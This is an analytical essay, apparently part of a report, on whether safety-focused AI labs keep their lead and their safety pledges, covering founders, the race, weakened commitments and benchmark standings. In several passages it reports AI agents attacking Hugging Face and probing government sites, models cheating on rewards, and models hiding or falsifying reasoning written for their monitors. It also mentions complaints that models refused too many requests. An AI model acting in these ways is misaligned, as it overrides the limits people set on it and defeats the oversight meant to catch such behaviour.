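We should not rely too heavily on this pattern, because the three foundings are not independent. OpenAI was a reaction to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so one group of friends and rivals accounts for most of the pattern. People could also expect very powerful AI without worrying about it. Page, if Musk's account is right, expected it and welcomed it. The founders were also not typical of people who worried about AI. Those who thought the danger overwhelming mostly did not start AI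 companies, while those who thought they could manage it did, so we should expect the founders to be unusually confident in themselves as well as worried.

### The later entrants

Six companies or laboratories that appeared after ChatGPT's launch allow a rough test. Two of them clearly go against the prediction:

- Musk founded xAI in 2023. He told the court in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", and has reportedly put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20% to 30%.
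- Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, after helping to lead a team at OpenAI that worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. The company's name describes its only planned product.

Both men had co-founded OpenAI, so they knew the arguments about AI's dangers years before the technology made money. They show that worried people can still start AI companies and find investors, but they belong to the earlier group, so their example is little evidence of what newcomers believe.

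Mistral fits this pattern well. Its leaders play down extreme risks, and its founders had worked at DeepMind and Meta, so people can evidently spend years at a worried founder's company without coming to share the worry. Meta's superintelligence lab, formed in 2025, also fits, though less neatly. In 2016 Zuckerberg had called Musk's fears "hysterical", according to a journalist's message in *OpenAI Email Archives*. Meta's leaders turned down their own researchers' requests to build very large language models, then invested heavily after ChatGPT's success, as the selection account predicts. But Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg hired to run the new lab, had recently co-written a paper warning that superintelligence could destabilise the world or escape control.

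The other two fit the prediction but not the explanation behind it. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund, and in his few interviews he talked about curiosity, open research and Chinese innovation far more than about catastrophe. He said he was aiming for AGI, not quick profit. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, has worked on AI for decades and thinks today's language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. He has also long ridiculed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Like the early founders, both men are pursuing an ambitious idea, but without the worry about AI. Perhaps believing in human-level AI and worrying about it went together only in one English-speaking network.

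Four of the six are less worried, and the two exceptions co-founded OpenAI. That supports the prediction, but six cases are few, and the label "less worried" is based largely on public remarks, which also serve commercial and political purposes. This comparison doesn't address whether any of the six could take the lead.

A founder's worry is also a poor predictor of how a company behaves. xAI failed the Future of Life Institute's index although its founder is among the most alarmed people in the industry, while Meta, whose chief executive has mocked such alarm, came fourth. The selection account is about founders' beliefs, but premise 3 requires later leaders to be worse in practice, so the decline in worried founders only modestly supports that premise.

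### Did the worried founders start the race?

Some critics accept all of this history and count it against the labs. They think people who feared AI brought it forward by years and started the competition that now makes it dangerous, so having them in the lead is a drawback. A 2025 forum essay made this case at length against Anthropic's founders.

Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. He wanted models capable enough to discuss human values with the people training them. He also argued that OpenAI should make its models bigger as fast as possible but delay their release, to gain time for safety work before less careful rivals caught up. For GPT-3 he wanted ten thousand of the most powerful chips available, when most researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. In January 2020 he and his colleagues published "scaling laws", which describe how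 a model's performance improves with its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. Any competitor could then use these laws to estimate how much its models would improve if it spent more on them.

Safety research also helped make the models useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Some of the method's inventors meant it as a first step towards supervising much more capable systems. *What just happened?* cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary GPT-3 model over 100 times its size. ChatGPT was trained with the same method. Researchers who had worked on scaling up language models also took the idea to other labs. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI's safety group for DeepMind in 2019, persuaded his new colleagues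 that they were falling behind, and helped start the lab's first large language model.

The founders usually answered that someone else would have done it anyway. The forum essay disputes this. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but its leaders would not pool their computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies began spending heavily only after ChatGPT showed there was a market. The essay's guess is that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. *What just happened?* adds that the "someone else" was often another lab full of people worried about AI, who were using the same excuse. Even Alexander, who wanted the safety-minded labs to stay in front, thought OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind.

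In the comments on the forum essay, a defender of the labs conceded that GPT-3 had sped up AI progress with no direct benefit to safety, but he still preferred what had happened. He argued that if worried people refuse to build AI, the main effect is to leave the work to people who "don't care about AI risk", and slower progress is a smaller effect. He thought that without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, large models would have come later, from companies indifferent to the danger, and would then have improved faster because chips would have been better.

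The last part of this is known as the *overhang* argument. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, whatever AI companies do. After a four-year delay, the first company to build a large model could get four times as much computing for the same money. Abilities would then jump when they might otherwise have climbed gradually, and researchers would have less time to study each stage. But AI companies' orders help pay for better chips. If a delay in AI also delays the chips, the jump shrinks and might disappear. When the essay's author raised this, the defender agreed that the boom had advanced AI chips, but said he still thought that earlier models led to a slower climb later.

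The critics' argument holds only if AI progress would have been delayed for a long time without these labs, and if later catching up would not have erased most of that delay. It also requires that researchers could have used the extra years, which is doubtful if useful safety research requires studying powerful models, though the years would have been valuable if that research is mostly theory. The defenders' argument holds only if other companies would have built large models before long, and would have been less careful in ways that affect the chance of catastrophe. It also requires that the labs stayed cautious despite the competition they themselves intensified.

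Google's behaviour before ChatGPT weakens the defenders' case. Hassabis told Mallaby, according to TBPN Digest, that Google had held back because it expected the public to be less tolerant of chatbots that make things up. Without OpenAI, the leader might have been a large, cautious company, at least for a while. But this caution was about embarrassment, and Google dropped it within months once a rival had a popular product. In the same comments, an early investor in Anthropic supported the defenders. He thought its founders would have easily raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists, so a refusal by worried investors would have changed little. That is plausible for 2021, when GPT-3 already existed, but much less so for DeepMind in 2010.

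The critics are probably right that these labs made large language models arrive sooner. It is much less certain that this made catastrophe more likely, because that depends on how other leaders would have behaved in their place and what researchers would have done with the extra time.

Someone could also think the labs should never have existed and still want them to stay ahead now, since closing them would not undo ChatGPT or stop the other companies. But part of the harm that critics describe is ongoing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that its staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly, according to Fortune (2026). People who believe their successors would be worse have a motive to hurry, and hurrying reduces the extra time their caution was supposed to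 provide.

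## Whether the leading labs' commitments hold under pressure

If the leading labs give up their promises as soon as keeping them hurts their business, the world would lose little when other companies overtook them. A good deal of recent history supports critics of the later-leader argument on this point. In 2023 or 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published some form of promise to hold back a model that was too dangerous, and all three have since weakened that promise or made it more conditional.

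### The promises and their later versions

| Company | Original promise | Later version | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: pause training of more powerful models if safety measures fall behind | February 2026, last revised in July: delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors | If one careful company pauses, the least careful ones set the pace |
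| OpenAI | December 2023: release nothing that still poses more than "medium" risk after safeguards, and stop developing anything that still poses "critical" risk | April 2025: safeguards must make the risk low enough, but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Such a release raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve |
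| Google DeepMind | May 2024: put release or development on hold, or add other protections, if a model reaches a warning level before safeguards are ready | February 2025: use of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer uses them |

Anthropic's original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, was that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outran its safety procedures. As late as October 2024, Anthropic described itself as committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In the 2026 rewrite it replaced this with a roadmap of safety goals, on which it will grade itself in public but which it does not treat as binding, and with three promises about competitors:

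- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
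- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

A model is highly capable in this sense if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI-driven research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one serious rival has weak safeguards, which is when Anthropic would lose most by pausing. The company now also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its own judgement at the time.

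Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition in the post announcing the rewrite. It said its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. It also said that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND considers the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation when speaking to the press.

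OpenAI attached conditions to its clause about rivals. Before relaxing a requirement, it would confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions are real limits, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Google DeepMind's commitments had allowed it from the start to add "other protections" instead of stopping.

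The Safety Index panel concluded in July 2026 that these three companies and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. It thought this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns, so they may well be strict judges. But anyone can compare the old and new wording, which changed in the same direction at all three companies.

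### How firm the old promises were

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On the day of the rewrite, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity conceded that Anthropic was responsible for how easily people had got the impression that it was tying itself down. A reader replied that Anthropic staff had said exactly that more than a dozen times, and had invited outsiders to hold the company to it. The staff were probably sincere, in which case the episode is more worrying than deception would be, because their belief in the commitment did little to preserve it.

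Altman likewise wrote that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns more, and he promised only to be transparent about when and why its principles change.

Anthropic built filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to meet its own standard for models that might help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, and has run them since May 2025. It credits its policy with forcing it to do this work and says the cost was reasonable. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now consider any lab's safety commitments worthless, which goes too far given this record, and that many others expect Anthropic to make some effort but nothing that would much interfere with its business. The record fits the narrower conclusion that Anthropic kept its promise while doing so was practical and changed it before reaching the levels where it no longer would be.

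The large rewrite also followed several small ones. In October 2024, Anthropic began requiring full assessments after every six months' worth of improvements instead of every three. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models that might need them. In May 2025, the month the stricter safeguards came into force, it stopped requiring its security to protect against sophisticated insiders. In July 2026, it narrowed guaranteed access to its unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

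Anthropic published a plausible reason each time it loosened a rule. For example, it said that very frequent assessments had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. Some changes tightened the rules instead. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust that appoints much of its board the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Still, a company that loosens several rules, each for a good reason, can end up with much weaker commitments without ever deciding to care less about safety.

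### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's promises once rested on its legal form as well as its published policies. In October 2025, it restructured after reaching agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The California memorandum left the original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a for-profit public benefit corporation. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has final authority over the release of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. Taylor (2026), the Foundation's chair, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the restructuring also opened the way for the Foundation to receive significant resources.

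These powers are strong on paper, but nine of the eleven Foundation directors who hold them also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by campaigners who oppose the arrangement. Those nine must therefore protect the mission while answering to investors for the company's value, with a share offering in prospect. The campaigners also count four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported the end of one of them, the mission alignment team. The count probably overstates the loss, since a company can move safety researchers into other groups and continue the work. But without a separate team, those researchers often have no leader who can object.

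The OpenAI Foundation's appointment of Paul Christiano in September 2026 is harder to interpret. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and is one of the best-known researchers on keeping AI under human control. He has warned of a real risk that people will irreversibly lose that control in the near future, and he does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The Foundation gave him seats on its board and on the safety committee, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's own board.

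California's memorandum required the Foundation to add one director of its own within a year, and his appointment met that deadline with about six weeks to spare. It also came soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had to appoint somebody, but it was free to choose someone other than one of its more alarmed critics. Two months earlier, it had filled seats on both boards with executives from banking and finance. The appointment will prove useful if the committee ever blocks a release that OpenAI's executives want.

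### How careful companies drift

Growth is part of the explanation, because it changes how much money a sacrifice involves and who must agree to it. In a forum exchange about how quickly AI might advance, one participant supposed that safe systems cost 10% more to build. He thought a few small labs might accept that, but the head of a trillion-dollar company would have got the job by protecting that sort of margin. The other participant disagreed, arguing that companies want products that work and talented staff, some of whom care about safety, and that visible accidents might frighten shareholders into accepting lower profits. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether accidents happen early enough and are small enough to learn from.

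Hiring dilutes a company's culture even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical lab of 100 people, 40 worry seriously about catastrophe. If the lab hires 900 more people and one in ten of them shares the worry, the proportion who worry falls from 40% to 13%. All three leaders have grown enormously. Resignations lower the proportion further when the most worried people are the most likely to resign.

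Investors add another kind of pressure. In early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing share offerings, and had to persuade Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI said that its model Astra had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that it would release the model broadly but restrict its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic released new versions of its models that addressed customers' complaints, including that the models refused too many requests. Anthropic has since gone public. Because it is a public benefit corporation, the law allows it to put its mission ahead of profit but does not require it to accept any particular loss.

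The fourth mechanism is the promise that depends on what competitors do. When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Executives who see a competitor win business they turned down have an obvious reason to make their next promise conditional.

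Such promises get weaker as the field gets larger. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model has strong ones. Suppose each competitor has an 80% chance of meeting that standard, independently of the others. The condition then holds 64% of the time with two such competitors and 26% of the time with six. A law or agreement binding all of them would change these figures, because their chances would no longer be independent. Without one, a longer timeline that let more companies reach the frontier could release Anthropic from its promise even if Anthropic still led. Under these policies, a careless company can do harm without taking the lead, contrary to what the later-leader argument usually assumes.

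### What the labs have given up

However, the labs did several things in 2026 that put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI halted development of its models in July, after the Hugging Face attack, and again in September, after finding that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI later said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but the pause did not push it out of the leading group.

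Anthropic initially restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. In October, it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension costs money and also has a safety drawback, since an agent may behave differently without internet access than it does in real use. The company also plans to give outside evaluators working inside it about as much access as its own risk assessors have, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

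These acts refute the prediction that the labs would do nothing to interfere with their business. They are weaker evidence that the labs would act before something went wrong, because OpenAI's two halts and Anthropic's suspension all followed incidents. OpenAI's decision in August to slow Astra's release is stronger evidence of that, because the company was responding to what the model might be able to do. None of these acts required a company to fall behind for long.

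A lab can withhold a model from the public and still use it internally. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks and that it had no plans to release. Staff were using it heavily for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it does much less to reduce the risk that the model sabotages the research and training that produce its successors, because that would happen inside the company. Anyone who mainly fears AI takeover should therefore give withheld releases less credit than someone who mainly fears biological weapons.

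### What employees fear

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) bases this on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

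The sources blamed two developments. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests, and more capable models are better at getting the reward by cheating. The labs have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

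Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer grasped how serious the danger was. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

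Anonymous sources are not a random sample, since worried people have more reason to call a journalist than contented ones. In September, Fortune quoted a researcher with a different impression of the hierarchy, who said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Perhaps executives are worried but carry on regardless, which would look to junior employees much like being out of touch.

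The report suggests that the leaders are building systems they cannot yet control, which is hard to reconcile with putting safety first. But it also shows that these companies employ many people who recognise the danger, argue about it at work and tell outsiders when they think their employer is getting it wrong. A lab that did not attract people worried about safety would produce fewer such leaks, so the lack of leaks would not be evidence that it was safer.

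### Proposals for shared limits

If labs weaken their promises because rivals might not keep similar ones, a shared promise should help. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed one. They said OpenAI would give up on superintelligence if building it meant losing human control of the future, and that other frontier labs should be ready to promise the same. Under their proposal, labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had enough safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

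OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not, as Constantin points out. It also calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI. So far, OpenAI has described a commitment it would like to share, but that commitment contains nothing specific that the company could break.

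Labs would also have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means better prediction. Labs would commit not to go below an agreed loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, which labs rarely do, and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He agreed that the companies had to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. But he thought loss had three weaknesses as a limit: it misses much of what makes a model capable, it is easy to game, and it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.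 Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, and loss does not register it. A lab could stop just short of the agreed loss, spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning, and end up with a much more capable model that technically complied. Worried employees blame reinforcement learning for models that cheat, and the lab would have relied on it more heavily.

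The exchange was more than talk, because two fierce rivals published commercially sensitive figures within weeks of each other. They also began to argue in public about how to limit themselves. This fits the labs' account that they would accept limits if others did, but it fits equally well with their critics' account that the labs favour any restraint that depends on somebody else. Observers won't be able to tell which account is right until a lab has to follow an agreed limit that harms its interests.

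### Weak compared with whom?

The later-leader argument depends only on today's leaders being safer than the companies that would replace them. Evidence that Anthropic weakened a promise therefore counts against the argument only if the likely successors are no worse. xAI's framework barely binds it, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral had no framework when the Safety Index panel reviewed them. Those four had no promises to weaken, but that doesn't make them more careful than a company that weakened one.

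In 2023, leading American AI companies began making eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on testing and security. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was little more than half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%. Like most such comparisons, this one favours companies that disclose a lot, but it too shows patchy compliance, with at least one leader well above the rest.

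If a careful leader's commitments are weak, less safety is lost when a careless one replaces it. In the invented example used earlier, a careful leader ran a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless one 20%, so an even chance of the careless one taking the lead raised the expected risk by 5 points. If the careful leader's promises are so unreliable that its true risk is 17%, the same chance of losing the lead adds only 1.5 points. Later leaders would still be worse in this case, but that would be a poor reason to hurry, since modest progress in safety research during the extra years would outweigh the difference. A 17% risk is also far too high for a careful leader, whatever the rival's figure, and someone who cares about the absolute level of risk will want outside constraints on both.

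A leader's safety standards may also drift over time. Suppose that today's careful leader runs a 10% risk, but that growth and competition would raise it to 16% over fifteen years. Later arrival would then be 6 points more dangerous even if the same company still led. If there were also an even chance that a careless company running a 20% risk had taken over, the expected risk would be 18%. Drift would account for 6 points of that 8-point rise, and the possible change of leader for 2. Critics who stress how fast the labs' promises have decayed may therefore be strengthening the case for early arrival, even as they undermine the idea that the present leaders are unusually careful.

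The effect of a longer timeline depends on why the labs' commitments weaken. If they weaken with time, as founders retire and new staff dilute the culture, a longer timeline will weaken them more. If the cause is that more powerful AI is worth more money and attracts more rivals, they will weaken as dangerous systems arrive, whether that happens in 2028 or 2045. Dilution by hiring fits the first explanation, but the wording of the promises fits the second better. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two and a half years after publishing it, when its models were close to the thresholds that would have triggered the most expensive safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both added their conditions about rivals within a year and a half of making their original promises.

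Incidents can also make labs more cautious. According to a source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the Hugging Face attack started a broader change in how the labs thought about scaling up safely. On balance, though, the main pressure on the labs' promises seems to have come from the approach of valuable and dangerous AI. To the extent that it did, the promises would weaken before such AI arrived, even if it arrived early, and people who value the present leaders' caution would do better to make the promises binding while those leaders still say they want that.

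## Whether the lead would pass to other companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more careful than most of their rivals, though perhaps not by much. The three have often overtaken one another, but the lead has stayed within this relatively careful group. The world would lose the benefit of their extra care only if another company took the lead, which is what Premise 2 requires.

### Who has led since 2012

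No index covers the first part of this history, so this account of it relies on landmark results. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, which persuaded much of the field to adopt the method. Google hired all three in 2013 and bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017. Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu also had strong laboratories, but Google came closest to leading for most of the decade. OpenAI took the lead with GPT-3 in 2020, at least among models that outsiders could use.

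Better measurements are available from 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, giving harder tests more weight. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, and they led for a median of about seven weeks.

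The seven-week figure understates how stable the lead was, because developers often overtake themselves. For example, three successive OpenAI models kept the company in first place from June to November 2025. Using the same data, the website Globaia counts only 12 changes of leading developer since GPT-4's release. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear to have held first place in that time.

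The leads have also been small. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, so a lead in points can be roughly converted into months. The October scores below come from Mantell and Stewart (2026) and the November scores from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), both in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Date | In front | Closest other developer | Gap in points | Gap in time |
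|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI, 150.0 | xAI, 147.1 | 2.9 | 2 months |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind, 153.4 | OpenAI, 150.5 | 2.9 | 2 months |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, 155.9 | Anthropic, 155.6 | 0.3 | 1 week |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, 161.3 | Anthropic, 161.0 | 0.3 | 1 week |
| 23 October 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, 169 | Google DeepMind, 166 | 3 | 2 months |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, 174 | OpenAI, 169 | 5 | 4 months |

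Most of these gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In June, OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models could each plausibly have scored anything from 158 to 170. The times are probably too long, since the best score rose by about 21 points in the year to November 2026. The index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it cannot show which company has the best unreleased model.

Other indices put other companies first, so which of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI leads depends largely on how the lead is defined. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index, one day after Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version of the index with Anthropic in first place (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Less than three weeks later, the model was behind both Anthropic and OpenAI. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, then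 ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and law (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, had a model level with OpenAI's o3 by July 2025, so a new company with enough money can get within a few months of the frontier in about two years. But by April 2026 xAI had fallen further behind, with a best score of 149 to OpenAI's 158.

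Meta, by contrast, gained on the leader. In April 2025 its Llama 4 Scout was almost 17 points behind o3, though this exaggerates the gap because Scout was not Meta's largest model. A year later its Muse Spark was only about 3 points behind the leader. By September a newer version of Muse Spark roughly equalled GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent, three points below Anthropic's best, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

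Google's releases in 2026 show that an established leader can fall behind and recover. At the beginning of September, its best released model scored 157 and OpenAI's scored 169, which put Google seven to ten months behind. Google had gone more than seven months without releasing a model above its smaller "Flash" class (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)), though it may have had better models internally. At the end of the month it gave selected users Gemini 4 Argon, which scores 166. Few companies could gain nine points in four weeks.

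### What keeps leaders in front

Computing power is the most obvious barrier to other companies, but it protects today's leaders less than it seems to. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, quarterly additions would be 16 times as large in three years. The chips a company owns now would soon be a small part of what it needed, so the advantage lies in being able to keep buying more. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Google designs its own AI chips, and the supplier that makes them doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter.

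This arrangement keeps out newcomers without billions of dollars, but not Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or anyone else who can spend on that scale. The companies most likely to take the lead are therefore already rich and well known, so we can form at least some opinion about how careful they are.

Skilled researchers are scarcer than chips, but they can leave for other companies. A group of them left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever later left it to co-found Safe Superintelligence. Meta assembled its new laboratory in 2025 largely by hiring from competitors. A leading company attracts researchers because it has the best models and the most computing power, but everyone who resigns takes knowledge of some of its methods with them.

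AI could change all of this if it speeds up its owner's research, because the company with the best model would then improve fastest and pull away. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, points out that OpenAI had a large lead in the summer of 2023, and many more users than anyone else to learn from, but did not pull away. This is good evidence about 2023, but GPT-4 could not do much research, and the models of late 2026 can. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was above the earlier trend. One would expect to see that first if AI had begun to speed up its own development, though Bogaart and colleagues call the score just one data point.

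Faster research could matter even if every company benefits equally. When the best score rises by 15 points a year, a rival that stays three months behind the leader is almost 4 points behind. If AI-driven research raised the pace to 60 points a year, the same delay would leave the rival 15 points behind, about as much as the whole field progressed in a typical recent year. A small lead could therefore matter far more when research becomes automated than it does today. That would favour today's leading companies if automation comes soon, or whichever companies lead at that point if it comes later.

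### What could unseat them

Companies behind the frontier can get close to the leaders by copying them. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models of 2026 have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Mantell and Stewart put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The true gaps may be larger, because open-weight developers seem to tune their models more aggressively for benchmarks.

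A company can't take the lead by copying alone, because it needs a better model to copy. Copying hurts the leader financially. If customers can get nearly the same abilities for much less a few months later, the leader has only those months to earn back what it spent. Epoch AI concludes that a company would find it hard to keep a market advantage unless it kept improving its models or competed on something else. A leader whose progress falters for a year may then no longer have the best model or enough revenue to build the next one.

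A new technical approach is more dangerous to leaders because it can make their experience less valuable. Google's researchers invented the transformer, and OpenAI built a lead on it. But the next change of method, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, came from an existing leader. OpenAI introduced them with its o1 models in autumn 2024, and the other leaders copied the idea within months. Companies that employ thousands of researchers and watch one another closely are hard to surprise with anything that works at small scale first. An approach that needed different chips or data, or that a rival managed to keep secret, would be a greater threat to them. LeCun's new company is betting that such an approach exists.

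The money could also run out. Forethought thinks that on a longer timeline AI may reach the limits of present methods and go through a "winter" in which valuations crash. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably suffer most because they depend on investors who expect enormous growth, while Google and Meta can pay for AI research out of their advertising businesses. A funding collapse would therefore hit the two companies that the later-leader argument favours, which have the highest safety ratings, and spare Google, whose rating is lower, and Meta, whose rating is lower still.

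### How long market pioneers keep their lead

Other industries offer many more cases than AI does. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) examined about 500 brands in 50 kinds of product, from chewing gum to video recorders, using magazines and books from when each product was new. Earlier research had found that the first company into a market usually did well for decades. But much of that research relied on surveys of companies that still existed, and successful companies tend to describe themselves as pioneers. More than half of the firms in one widely used database did so.

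In the 36 markets where the true pioneer, meaning the first firm to sell the product, could be identified, it had failed in 47% and still led in only 11%. For products introduced after the Second World War, the pioneer typically led for just five years. The first personal computer came from MITS, a firm few people now remember. Contemporaries could also be badly wrong about which firms were safe. In 1967 a financial magazine described the restaurant chain Howard Johnson's as the "most strongly entrenched factor" in its industry.

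However, the same study found that "early leaders", the firms with the largest market share when a market first began to grow quickly, did much better. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8% of them had failed, and more than half still led.

So it matters a great deal whether today's AI companies are pioneers or early leaders. OpenAI looks like a pioneer because it was among the first to sell access to a large language model. But hundreds of millions of people now use these products and the market is growing fast, so OpenAI and its two main rivals look more like early leaders. Nobody can identify the early growth phase with confidence until it is over, though. If AI that can do most human work is still twenty years away, the market of 2026 may come to look like the computer market of 1951, when Remington Rand made the first commercial sale of a mainframe in America.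 IBM entered two years later and dominated the business by 1955.

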